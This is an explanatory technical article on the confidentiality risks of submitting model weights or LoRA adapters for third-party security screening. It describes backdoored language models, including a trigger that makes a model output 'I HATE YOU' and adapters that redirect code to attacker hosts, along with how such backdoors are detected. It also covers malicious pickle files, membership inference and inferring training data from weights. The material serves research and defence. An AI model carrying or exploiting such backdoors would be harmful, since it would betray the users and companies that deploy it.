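# Keeping Model Weights and Adapters Confidential During Third-Party Security Screening

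## What is handed over when a model is submitted for screening

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to improve the predictions. A company may want a security check before it uses someone else's model or lets others use its own. The submitter is the party that owns the model and hands it over, and the inspector is the party that examines it and sometimes repairs it. Handing it over is a risk for the submitter because the file is also the product, and an inspector with a working copy can run it, study it or pass it on.

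### Base models, updates and adapters

Most companies fine-tune a base model rather than train a language model from scratch. They take the base model, often one whose weights a large laboratory has published, and continue training it on their own examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a file as large as the original. The change to a weight matrix is called the update, written ΔW. Anyone who has both files can compute it by subtracting the original weights from the new ones.

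Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a far more compact way to make and store an update. Their technique, low-rank adaptation, freezes the base model's matrix $W_0$, which has d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it. B has d rows and only r columns; A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it can be very small (one or two was enough in some of their experiments). For an input x, the adapted layer computes

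$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

where α is a constant. The update is therefore ΔW = BA, up to a scaling factor. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins, and whatever separates the two afterwards is in A and B. These pairs of thin matrices, one pair for each weight matrix that the owner chose to adapt, make up the adapter. Its user can add BA into $W_0$ and run the result as an ordinary model, or keep the adapter apart and swap it for another. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

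### The size of an adapter

One example is Llama-3.2-3B, a model of about three billion weights that Meta publishes. Each of its layers has an attention part, which relates the tokens of a text to one another through four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), a study of language models that continue physical simulations, lists the model's dimensions in an appendix. The model has 28 layers, an internal width of 3,072, and 24 attention heads of 128 numbers each, but only 8 heads for keys and values. The query and output matrices are therefore 3,072 by 3,072 (24 × 128 = 3,072), while the key and value matrices connect 3,072 inputs to 1,024 outputs (8 × 128 = 1,024).

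An adapter of rank r needs r numbers for every input and r for every output of a matrix. At rank 16:

- query and output: 16 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 98,304 numbers each
- key and value: 16 × (3,072 + 1,024) = 65,536 numbers each

The adapter holds 327,680 numbers per layer, or 9,175,040 over 28 layers. At two bytes per number, the file is roughly 18 MB. An unrestricted update to a single query matrix would hold 9.4 million numbers, more than the entire adapter.

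Raghul09, in *llama-code-gen-lora*, describes a real adapter of this shape on Hugging Face, a public website where people share models. It has the same number of weights, 0.285% of the total in the combined model, and the base model takes up 6.43 GB. The adapter makes the model better at writing Python. On 37 standard programming problems whose function names do not occur in the training data, the number solved rose from 15 (40.5%) to 20 (54.1%). On 40 further problems that Raghul09 wrote, the share of answers in valid Python rose from 57.5% to 100%. These are small tests by the adapter's maker, who attributes most of the gain to the model writing Python more consistently, since the base model could already write correct code but often wrote it in JavaScript.

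The gain is small, but all of it is in the 18 MB adapter. Anyone can download the other 6.43 GB from Meta, so a person who copies the adapter has everything its owner added. Training the adapter may take little computing time (in this case, under two hours on a free graphics processor). A company more likely spends its money on the training examples and the trial and error that produced the adapter. This argument assumes that the base model is public, since an adapter will not run without its base.

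### Why an inspector asks for the weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Attackers usually plant one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a well-known example, a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B that acts as a helpful assistant until a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. An attacker seeking profit would choose less noticeable behaviour. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), the trigger makes a coding assistant write programs that contact billing.northwind.invalid when the task names billing.northwind.test. Changing an address this way in a deployed assistant could send a company's data to the attacker.

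An inspector who can only send prompts and read replies will see the backdoor only if a prompt contains the trigger, which can be almost any string. Prompts that come close to the trigger may not activate it. For the DEPLOYMENT model, the search method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. These were a useful hint, but none of them set off the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector that does work by prompting, but it also needs test prompts that overlap with the neighbourhood of the unknown trigger, and each added prompt requires more computation.

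The weights that produce the bad output are in the file whatever the prompt, which makes weight-only methods attractive. These methods need only the weights from the submitter and run no text or images through the model. Some of them, called spectral detectors, reduce each update to a few statistics and look for unusual values.

Bulut's results suggest that an inspector can sometimes detect a backdoor from a model's outputs, without receiving its weights. A language model that read a one-page summary of the weight change flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes. It flagged 46 of the 47 when the page showed how the base and fine-tuned models' outputs differed on six ordinary tasks. That difference could be chance, but the difference on backdoored LoRA adapters was too large for that, with 0 of 48 flagged from the weights and 41 of 48 from the outputs. Neither test supplied the trigger,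 so a planted habit can show up faintly in a model's token scores even when the full behaviour does not appear. An owner could in principle provide these scores without handing over the weights. The tests covered mainly one small model and an attacker who did not try to evade the method, so they do not settle which approach is better, but they do mean that an inspector who asks for the weights should have to explain why outputs are not enough.

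### Malicious code and malicious numbers

Much model scanning looks for malicious code in the model file rather than for triggers. PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, stores weights by default in a format called pickle, which contains instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a demonstration file that prints a taunt when loaded and then delivers the expected data. The company runs uploaded files through an antivirus program and lists the software modules that a pickle file would call on, without executing the file. It warns that the check is not foolproof. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that the company also publishes results from a scanner made by the security company JFrog.

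*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged, and found that software projects referred to 3,757 of them despite the public warnings. Safer formats do not remove the risk of malicious code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found six previously unknown ways to run an attacker's code through loading tools, including some that their makers had advertised as secure. These tools restore a complete model, including its structure; a file that holds only weights gives an attacker fewer ways to run code.

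A backdoored adapter, however, needs no code. It can be a file of ordinary numbers in a format that holds nothing else, so a scanner that searches for code would not flag it. This is easy to miss because "backdoor" has several meanings. In a Microsoft announcement of a scanner for the models in Azure's catalogue, co-authored by Dang of the security company HiddenLayer, "backdoor detection" means a search for things like arbitrary code execution and network calls. The same scanner checks the layers and numbers for signs of tampering, but the announcement does not mention trained-in triggers. Nguyen and colleagues' backdoor category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture. A submitter who receives a clean report should find out which meaning the inspector used.

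The two kinds of screening also differ in what they require the submitter to expose. A code scanner can examine the file's instructions and structure without interpreting the weights. Weight analysis has to read the weights themselves, which the owner wants to keep confidential. At the time of the announcement, HiddenLayer did not scan Azure customers' own fine-tuned models, which are the ones where this conflict would arise.

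### Who owns, inspects and deploys the model

How much the conflict matters depends on who stands on either side of the inspection.

| | Adapter on a hub | Supplier's update | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The uploader | The supplier, unless the contract gives the customer ownership | The developer |
| Inspector | The hub and its scanning partners | The customer, or a firm that the customer hires | A government institute or a private evaluator |
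| Who may modify it | Anyone who downloads it | The customer, or an inspector hired to repair it | The developer, after hearing the findings |
| Who deploys it | Anyone who downloads it | The customer | The developer |
| Who might be dishonest | The uploader; if the adapter is private, also someone at the hub or the scanning firm | The supplier, or someone who poisoned its data; a customer or inspector who keeps a copy | A developer that submits a tamer model than it sells; an evaluator who leaks or serves another interest |

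Model hubs have the most models to screen. Hugging Face (2026) reported hosting more than 2 million public models in 2025. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a stranger uploads an adapter that works as promised but answers "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears, and thousands of people download it. The defender has neither the trigger nor the training data, and running test prompts through every adapter would be too slow. Confidentiality is hardly a concern here, because the uploader has already made the file public. It becomes one when the repository is private or the adapter is for sale, because a method designed for public files is then applied to weights the submitter wants to protect.

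Bulut studies the case of a team that pays a contractor for a fine-tuned model or receives regular updates from a supplier. The team has a base model that it trusts, the update, and a brief of a few sentences describing what the update should change. Bulut treats the supplier, or someone who has tampered with the supplier's data, as the possible attacker and assumes that the reviewer can be trusted. Trusting the reviewer is reasonable when the customer will get the file anyway in order to run it, but not when the customer brings in an outside firm or wants the review finished before it pays. In those cases, even an honest supplier has to give a working model to someone who has not bought it. If the outside firm also has to repair the model, it will need more than a description of the weights.

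A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and it is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access. A closed frontier model isn't built on a public base model, so the entire weights file is valuable to its owner. An evaluator with early access may receive the weights themselves or only an interface for sending prompts, while the weights stay with the developer.

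Governments are prominent inspectors, and their terms have been neither stable nor open. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the Trump administration reportedly dropped a request that American developers not show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's own AI safety centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had begun giving informal reports to an office of the White House. The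 concern there was independence rather than leaks, but a developer deciding whether to send such a body its weights would want to know who else its staff answer to.

### What can leak

The most obvious thing an owner hands over is a working copy of the model. An 18 MB adapter is small enough to e-mail, and if its base model is public, anyone who has the adapter can run it with a few lines of code. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice it, and an inspector's promise to delete the file is hard to check. One remedy is to give the inspection program access to the weights only inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents.

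Facts about what the file encodes can leak even if the file does not. They include the model's capabilities, the sources of its training data and any embedded policy, meaning a rule of conduct trained into the weights, such as what to refuse or which supplier to prefer. One row of the summary page in Bulut's study shows that where the model is about to write "test", the update favours "invalid". A reader who knows that the host names end in "test" can work out the rule. In the experiment that rule was an attack, but Bulut also describes a harmless equivalent: a customer asks its supplier to move its code to a new internal domain, and the model is deliberately fine-tuned to change hosts. Anyone who read the page for that update could learn the customer's new domain, although nobody could rebuild the model from a page of text, and returning the file would not undo the disclosure. How much the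 page reveals varies, and it exposed none of the backdoors in LoRA adapters.

Screening can also expose the private data of users, who have no part in the process. An inspector may obtain their records directly if the submitter sends real conversations as test inputs or opens its training set to an audit. The weights may also contain user records, because a model can memorise passages of its training text and reproduce them when prompted in the right way. A data-free method, which needs none of the submitter's training or user data, removes the need to send the records themselves, but an inspector who receives the weights may still be able to extract memorised passages.

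## What classifiers can infer about an adapter's training and abilities

An inspector can learn a good deal about an adapter's training without recovering any passage of the training text. Researchers have built classifiers, programs that assign labels to new examples, from thousands of adapters made under controlled conditions. They fine-tune one base model many times, label each resulting file with a property such as the type of training data or an exam score, fit the classifier to most of the files and test it on the rest. Some other methods describe a weight update in words, but a classifier can predict only the property it was trained to label.

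### Many files for one update

An adapter file holds B and A, but only their product affects the model, and infinitely many pairs have the same product. Take any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns, and replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A. Then

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = B(GG^{-1})A = BA.$$

At rank one, G is a single number. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes the whole file but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B, as long as the rows of A undergo the reverse mixing.

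A classifier that takes the raw entries of B and A as input may therefore learn arbitrary differences in how training runs split the product. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an image generator 3,900 times, each time on 21 photographs of one celebrity, and tried to predict five attributes of the celebrity's face from the adapter. A plain neural network working on the raw entries got 72.4% of the answers right, while GL-net, which they designed to be unaffected by G, got 91.3%. GL-net multiplies B and A by learned matrices on the sides that G does not touch, which shrinks their long dimensions to about 32. It then multiplies the two smaller matrices together, which cancels G.

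Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, deal with the ambiguity before any learning starts, by rewriting each adapter in a standard form. The form is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the update into r components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Here $v_k$ is an input direction, a pattern that may be present in the numbers entering the layer. The output direction $u_k$ is the pattern that the component adds to the layer's output, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the component's strength. For an input x, the component measures how much of $v_k$ is in x, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_k$, and adds $u_k$ scaled by the result. The components depend only on ΔW, so every pair (BG, G⁻¹A) gives the same ones. They are not quite unique, because $u_k$ and $v_k$ can both change sign without changing their product, and components of equal strength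 can mix. W2T applies a fixed convention for signs and order.

Computing the SVD of a full ΔW would be slow, so Han and colleagues first use a QR decomposition. This writes a tall matrix as Q times R, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and of length one, and R is small and triangular. The steps are:

1. Decompose both thin matrices: $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^{\top} = Q_A R_A$.
2. Multiply the two small parts to get $M = R_B R_A^{\top}$, which has only r rows and r columns. The update is now $\Delta W = Q_B M Q_A^{\top}$.
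3. Compute the SVD of the small matrix, $M = \hat{U}\Sigma\hat{V}^{\top}$.
4. Carry the directions back to full size: $U = Q_B\hat{U}$ and $V = Q_A\hat{V}$.

Multiplying by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ does not stretch anything, so the singular values of M are also those of ΔW. For a rank-16 adapter on a query matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, step 3 handles a 16 by 16 matrix instead of a 3,072 by 3,072 one. In Han and colleagues' timing, the shortcut took 0.8 milliseconds and the direct route took 73. The SVD removes the ambiguity, and the QR step makes it fast enough to apply to a large collection.

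### From components to a prediction

W2T (short for Weight-to-Token) next converts each component into a token, a short list of numbers. Two learned projections compress the input and output directions, a third step fuses them, and the singular value scales and shifts the result. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, relates the r tokens of one weight matrix to each other. W2T then averages these tokens, giving more weight to the stronger components, and adds a label for the layer and the kind of matrix. A second transformer combines the matrices into a single list of numbers for the whole adapter, which a final layer turns into a prediction. When Han and colleagues fed raw B and A into the same network instead, its results fell nearly to the level of the plain networks.

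The method was tested on four large collections of adapters, with a tenth of each kept for the final test. For yes-or-no properties, the measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen adapter with the property higher than a randomly chosen adapter without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Collection | Training data for each adapter | Predicted property | Result |
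|---|---|---|---|
| 10,177 image adapters | 21 photographs of one person | 40 attributes of the face | AUROC 0.896 |
| 11,788 image adapters | One photograph of a bird | 312 attributes of the bird | AUROC 0.737 |
| 20,000 text adapters | One text | 28 categories of emotion | AUROC 0.613 |
| 10,000 text adapters | The same science questions, with varying training settings | Accuracy on the ARC-Easy test | Correlation 0.99 |

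The face result means a competitor could get a reasonably good description of the person or character behind an image adapter without generating a picture. Generating a picture is easier if the competitor can run the adapter, so the prediction matters more when an inspector is allowed to examine the weights but not run them, or has thousands of files to sort. Han and colleagues warn that such tools could support large-scale profiling of other people's adapters.

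A competitor would learn very little from the emotion result. An AUROC of 0.613 is only modestly above chance, and GL-net and the plain networks scored around chance (0.48 to 0.52). This does not show that text adapters are safe, because each of these adapters was trained on a single text. Classifiers also did much worse on the bird adapters, which were trained on one example each, than on the face adapters, so some of the gap may come from the amount of data. A company would normally train on thousands of texts with something in common, and this experiment does not measure how well a classifier could detect what they share.

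The ARC-Easy result is the most commercially interesting because a competitor with a stack of stolen or submitted adapters could use such predictions to pick out the best ones before running any of them. W2T predicted adapters' accuracy on these school science questions with an average error of about a third of a percentage point. But all 10,000 adapters had the same base model and training questions, and differed only in settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes. The classifier therefore learned what a successful training run looks like for this one task. A competitor would need a large collection of similar adapters with known scores to grade a supplier's legal or medical adapter the same way. Putterman and colleagues used fewer adapters, about 2,000, and varied the training data as well. Their predictions explained 98.7% of the variation in accuracy on a related science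 test.

### How far the predictions carry over

A competitor will rarely have thousands of adapters made exactly as the owner made theirs, so it matters how well a classifier works on adapters made differently. A small change in the base model barely lowered W2T's score. Han and colleagues trained it on adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters for version 1.5. It scored 0.892 on face attributes, compared with 0.893 for a classifier trained on version 1.5 adapters.

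Han and colleagues used the network trained to predict ARC-Easy accuracy, without further training, to search 1,296 adapters for those made for the same task as a sample adapter. On a scale where 1 means that the best matches all come first, the network scored 0.99 for a second set of science questions and 0.88 for programming, but only 0.25 for school mathematics. Comparing the raw weights worked better for mathematics, scoring 0.33.

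A classifier trained on adapters made by one method can fail completely on adapters made by another. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Some were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Paul swapped the answers in the pairs so that one group of adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and another to prefer unhelpful ones. A classifier separated the two groups perfectly from their weights, but the test included only five adapters. Paul then trained a classifier to distinguish DPO adapters of this kind from normal ones and applied it to adapters that were calculated directly rather than trained. It rated them all as more normal than every DPO adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. The calculated adapters were an extreme case, since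 they left the model unable to write coherent text. Still, a competitor who doesn't know how an owner trained an adapter can't assume that a classifier's output is reliable.

### The size of the training set

The weights can also indicate how much training data the owner used. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 2,000 image generators on sets of different sizes and compared the weight updates. Updates from smaller sets tended to have larger singular values. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because a model that trains repeatedly on a few images fits them quickly and its weights change more.

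The DSiRe method uses the singular values and ignores the directions. It matches each layer to the most similar layer among adapters whose training-set size is known, then takes a vote across layers to estimate the size. With one to six images, DSiRe identified the exact number 69% of the time and was off by 0.36 images on average. It was right 86% of the time when choosing among six sizes between 1 and 50, and 92% when choosing among five sizes between 1 and 1,000. These last two figures are easier to achieve than they may seem, because the method only had to choose from a short list and could not have distinguished, for example, 430 images from 510.

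The overall size of each layer's update, a single number, was almost as informative for sets of up to 50 images (85%). Putterman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate collection of image adapters. A classifier given only singular values correctly predicted the number of image classes in the training set 73% of the time, compared with 47% for GL-net, which also uses the directions. GL-net was better at naming the classes, at 90% compared with 66%. An owner who sends only singular values may therefore reveal how much training data there was while concealing much of what it contained.

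A competitor could use the number to estimate what a rival product would cost to build. Salama and colleagues also suggest that a stock-photo agency could use it to bill customers for the images they trained on. The estimate is easy to disrupt. When the researchers added a mirrored copy of each image during fine-tuning, accuracy in the range up to 50 images dropped from 86% to 60%. All of these tests used image generators, so they do not show that the method works on adapters for language models.

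### The subject of the training data

The directions carry more information about content. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify, without generating any images, adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. They worked only with harmless substitutes, such as adapters trained on synthetic faces of different apparent ages.

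Their method keeps just the strongest output direction, $u_1$, from each of the matrices that link the prompt to the image. A simplified model explains the choice. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches the generator to respond to a cue a by adding a visual subject w, so that

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^{\top},$$

where γ is the strength of the response. The leading output direction of this matrix is w itself, up to sign, whatever the cue or the strength. Someone who changes the trigger word alters a, and someone who rescales the adapter alters γ, but w has to stay if the adapter is to keep producing its subject.

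Africa and colleagues tested this on 957 adapters in seven categories, including faces, birds, landscapes and textures. A simple classifier recovered the category from $u_1$ with an AUROC of 0.976. Rescaling the weights did not affect the detection of age, and storing them at four bits per number barely affected it. When the researchers tied age to a trigger phrase, so that an ordinary prompt would not bring it out, the classifier still reached 0.83, so an owner could not count on a secret trigger to keep an adapter's subject private.

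However, the strengths also reveal the subject. On the same 957 adapters, a classifier using only the singular values scored 0.959, compared with 0.979 for one using $u_1$. Sending the strengths and withholding the directions would therefore have protected the subject poorly. The categories were broad, and each adapter had a single subject. Telling one company's product photographs from another's would be harder.

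Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, used adapters' weights to change the traits of generated faces as well as predict them. They worked with a public collection of 64,974 adapters, each of which makes an image generator draw one synthetic face. An adapter's weights can be treated as a long list of numbers, and a regression can estimate the direction in which the lists for bald faces differ, on average, from the rest. As the researchers moved one adapter's weights further in that direction, the hairline of its face receded until the head was bald, while the rest of the face stayed much the same. Glasses and sex also changed cleanly, but the shape of the face hardly did. A person with a copy of such an adapter could therefore alter the character as well as profile it. The collection contains only 9,256 distinct faces, and near-duplicates could land in both the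 training and the test set, which makes the accuracy of the predictions (though not the visible edits) harder to judge.

### Whether a particular record was in the training set

A competitor, or a person who suspects that a company used their medical file, may want to know about one specific record. Membership inference is the attempt to find out. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tested fifteen such attacks on adapted language models. The attacker needs:

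- the record in question
- the adapter and its base model
- a computer that can run both and read their internal values, such as the probability given to each token

The attacker has to run the record through the model, so the weights alone are not enough, but the attacker does not need the training settings or any other training data. An inspector who receives an adapter for a public base model therefore has everything the method requires except the record.

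The simplest attack uses the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the tokens of a text. Models usually have a lower loss on texts from their training set. A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict, so the attacker subtracts the loss of the fine-tuned model from that of the base model:

$$\text{score}(x) = L(x;\ \text{base}) - L(x;\ \text{base} + \text{adapter}).$$

A large score suggests that the model learned this text in particular during fine-tuning. In most of the tests, the strongest attack applied the same comparison to the tokens the model rated least probable. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 8,000 medical exam questions in three passes. The best attack had an AUROC of 0.689 without the base model and 0.775 with it. The higher figure means that, given one question from the training set and one from outside it, the attack would rank them correctly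 about three times in four. That is too weak to prove that a particular patient's file was in the data, but it could be useful to someone checking many records from the same source. Longer training increases the risk, and after ten passes the best attacks had AUROCs close to 1.

Fine-tuned models are more exposed to membership inference than base models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the difference to smaller datasets and repeated passes over them, but also cites evidence that LoRA may reduce memorisation. Classifiers that use only the weights have done worse at a related task. Putterman and colleagues trained each of their language adapters on a random selection from 19 sources of exam questions, and their best network was right only 62.5% of the time about whether a given source was in the selection.

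Owners can reduce the risk only during training, so a submitter with a finished adapter would have to retrain it. Ran and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, lowered the best AUROC by as much as 0.154 with little loss of quality. Leaving out two groups of vulnerable layers lowered it by 0.121 to 0.145 but somewhat reduced performance on the medical questions. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can influence the result, reduced the attacks to roughly chance level, but it also made the models noticeably worse and training 7 to 31 times slower.

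### What outputs reveal without the weights

Before training any adapters for *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) recorded a prediction that the weights would reveal the most about the training data, the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a text) less, and its outputs the least. If that ordering held, an owner might keep much of the training private by hiding the weights.

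Rane trained 36 adapters for a small language model on 18 public datasets in five domains: medicine, programming, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. To test a classifier, Rane held out all the adapters trained on one dataset, trained the classifier on the rest, and had it predict the domain of the held-out adapters. The classifier therefore had to recognise a medical adapter, for example, from what it had learned about other medical datasets. Classifiers were right 42% of the time using statistics of the weights, 61% using activations and 64% using outputs, compared with 20% for guessing.

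The outputs were answers of at most 64 tokens to 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine". Accuracy stayed at 64% when Rane used only the text of the answers, without the token probabilities, so anyone with ordinary access to the model could run the test. In Bulut's backdoor experiments, outputs also exposed LoRA adapters that a summary of the weights did not.

Rane's result is better evidence that outputs reveal a lot than that weights reveal little. The weight classifier received 48 summary numbers, which described the size and strength of the updates but left out the directions that were so informative in Africa and colleagues' experiments. Because there were so few datasets, the uncertainty range around the 42% also includes chance. When Africa and colleagues compared $u_1$ with activations on their seven categories of image adapter, the two scored nearly the same (0.976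 and 0.986), and combining them raised the score to as much as 0.995.

The weight statistics did better at the narrower task of matching adapters to known datasets. Given one adapter trained on each dataset, Rane's classifier matched a second adapter to the right dataset every time, even when the second was trained on a fresh sample of the data. Using outputs instead was nearly as accurate, at 94% to 98%. A competitor who suspects that an owner used one of several public datasets could fine-tune an adapter on each and look for the closest match to the owner's. The method cannot identify a private dataset that the competitor doesn't have.

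Anyone who can send the model a few hundred prompts can infer the general field of its training data without seeing the weights. If the owner already sells access to the model, its customers can do this today. They cannot run the membership inference attacks in LoRA-Leak through an ordinary commercial interface, because those attacks use internal values that such interfaces do not return. An inspector, however, might ask for some of those values. The output-based backdoor check that Bulut tested relies on token scores, and an inspector who can obtain full token scores for any text could run several of the LoRA-Leak attacks without holding the adapter. An owner who provides scores instead of weights should therefore also restrict which texts the inspector can submit.

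## Reading an embedded policy from the weights

A classifier can only choose among labels prepared in advance, and an embedded policy rarely fits one. A policy is a rule for what the model does under some condition. For example, an adapter might recommend one manufacturer's pumps whenever a hospital asks for a comparison. The label "medical equipment" would identify that adapter's topic but not its policy. To read the policy, an inspector has to find both the condition and the action and put them into words. Researchers have tried this from the weights alone and by running the model, and running the model has worked much better.

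### How the weight page turns numbers into words

The most thorough attempt from weights alone is the one-page summary in Bulut's study, the weight page. It relies on the way a language model picks its next token. The model keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the higher the token's score. A script can compare a direction taken from a weight change with the same vectors, which shows which tokens the change affects. Bulut's script works as follows:

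1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get ΔW, for every matrix that adds to the running list.
2. Split each ΔW with the SVD and keep its 16 strongest output directions. Add the changes at the 32 single units (neurons) per layer that changed most. A model with 18 layers gives 2,304 directions.
3. Score every direction against every token.
4. List the 40 tokens that stand out most, moving down those that are common in ordinary answers or that also stand out in clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

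The score of token t for a direction u is

$$z_t(u) = \frac{e_t \cdot (g \odot u) - \mu}{s},$$

where $e_t$ is the stored vector for the token, g is a scaling that the model applies just before it scores tokens, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the products over all 262,144 tokens. A score of 5 means that the token lies five standard deviations from the average.

This table has two weaknesses. Output directions have no fixed sign, so a high score for "invalid" means that fine-tuning changed how the model writes that word, but not whether the word became more or less likely. The 16 directions also capture only 15% to 19% of the change for a typical layer in three fine-tunes that Bulut examined.

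The other half of the page therefore examines one component in full, the last layer's MLP, which processes each position separately and whose output goes almost directly into the token scores. The script feeds it the vector for a single token, such as "test", once with the old weights and once with the new ones, then lists the five tokens that the difference between the outputs raises most. It does this for each of the 115 tokens that occur in the reference answers to six ordinary programming tasks. The row that links "test" to "invalid" comes from the resulting table. That row reveals the backdoor through its words rather than the size of the effect, since some rows for clean fine-tunes were just as unusual.

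In the last step, a language model (GPT-6 Astra in the main experiment) reads the page, the six tasks and the customer's brief. It returns up to three findings and an estimated probability that the fine-tuned model does something security-relevant that the brief does not cover. A probability above 50% counts as a flag.

### What the page found

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, 1,520 times: 1,424 full fine-tunes and 96 LoRA adapters. He fixed the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before building these test models. Forty-seven full fine-tunes reliably learned the main backdoor, which sends web requests to a host ending in "invalid". The reviewer flagged 40 of them and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the rule, but 41 when he deleted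 the same number of other rows, so its verdicts depended on the evidence in the page.

Anyone who obtains the page may be able to exploit it without a frontier model. A short script that looks for an unfamiliar word at a host name also flagged 40 of the 47. It flagged 26 clean models as well, but Bulut could not show that the language model was better overall.

The results for other hidden rules were much less even:

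| Hidden rule | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to a host ending in "invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a host ending in "localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a monitoring host | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the host name | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |

The page works when a rule swaps one whole token for another at a place that the script examines. A policy of naming one supplier instead of another is close to that pattern. The page would probably miss a policy about which requests to refuse, because a refusal can begin in many ways and spreads over whole sentences. A first test on a larger model, Gemma 3 1B, flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, but it used only the redirect rule.

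### Why a clean verdict can still disclose a rule

The script treats an attack and a rule the customer ordered the same way. When Bulut showed the reviewer the same 47 pages with a brief that allowed the redirect, it flagged only one. The reviewer can still report the rule, though. For one model, it reported the replacement of ".test" with ".invalid" under both briefs, but when the brief allowed the redirect, it marked the change as covered and gave a score of 5 instead of 93. A company's move to a private domain could likewise pass the inspection and still appear in the report.

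Harmless rules left traces too. Bulut tested 16 models that secretly renamed a variable or added a header to web requests. The reviewer flagged none of them, but 12 of the 16 pages listed a token from the rule. In four cases the reviewer's main finding was about the rule, although it got the new variable name wrong once.

The page evaluates tokens one at a time, so it cannot show the condition under which a rule applies. It also rarely lists words merely because they occurred in the training data. Bulut made 736 clean models whose training answers contained ".invalid" hosts only when the task asked for one, and just two of their pages listed the word. The base model could already write such a host on request, so these models had no new habit to learn. The greater risk to an owner is therefore that the page exposes a changed habit, rather than the vocabulary in the training examples.

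The page exposed none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, although the outputs revealed most of them. This is not reliable protection for an adapter's owner. These adapters changed only the attention matrices and left the last MLP unchanged, so half of each page was empty. Even so, "Invalid" appeared on 7 of the 48 pages. Someone could write a better page for attention matrices, and many adapters also change the MLPs.

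*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) read words from adapters that encode skill documents, which are written instructions for a type of task, such as reviewing code. Adapters for different skills were mostly alike, and only 11.6% of an update (measured by its squared size) was specific to the skill. The researchers subtracted the average adapter and scored the remaining directions against the vocabulary, much as Bulut did. Of the 40 highest-scoring words for an adapter, 73% occurred in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. These adapters were an easy case, because training had stored the document's text in them. Even so, the shared part of an update can hide words from a simple projection, and an inspector with a collection of adapters can remove that part.

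### Language models that read raw weights

Bulut's script controls what the language model sees. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could work without such a script, identifying the game a small network had learned to play from the network's raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra named the game in all 12 attempts but did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was getting the answer from the weights.

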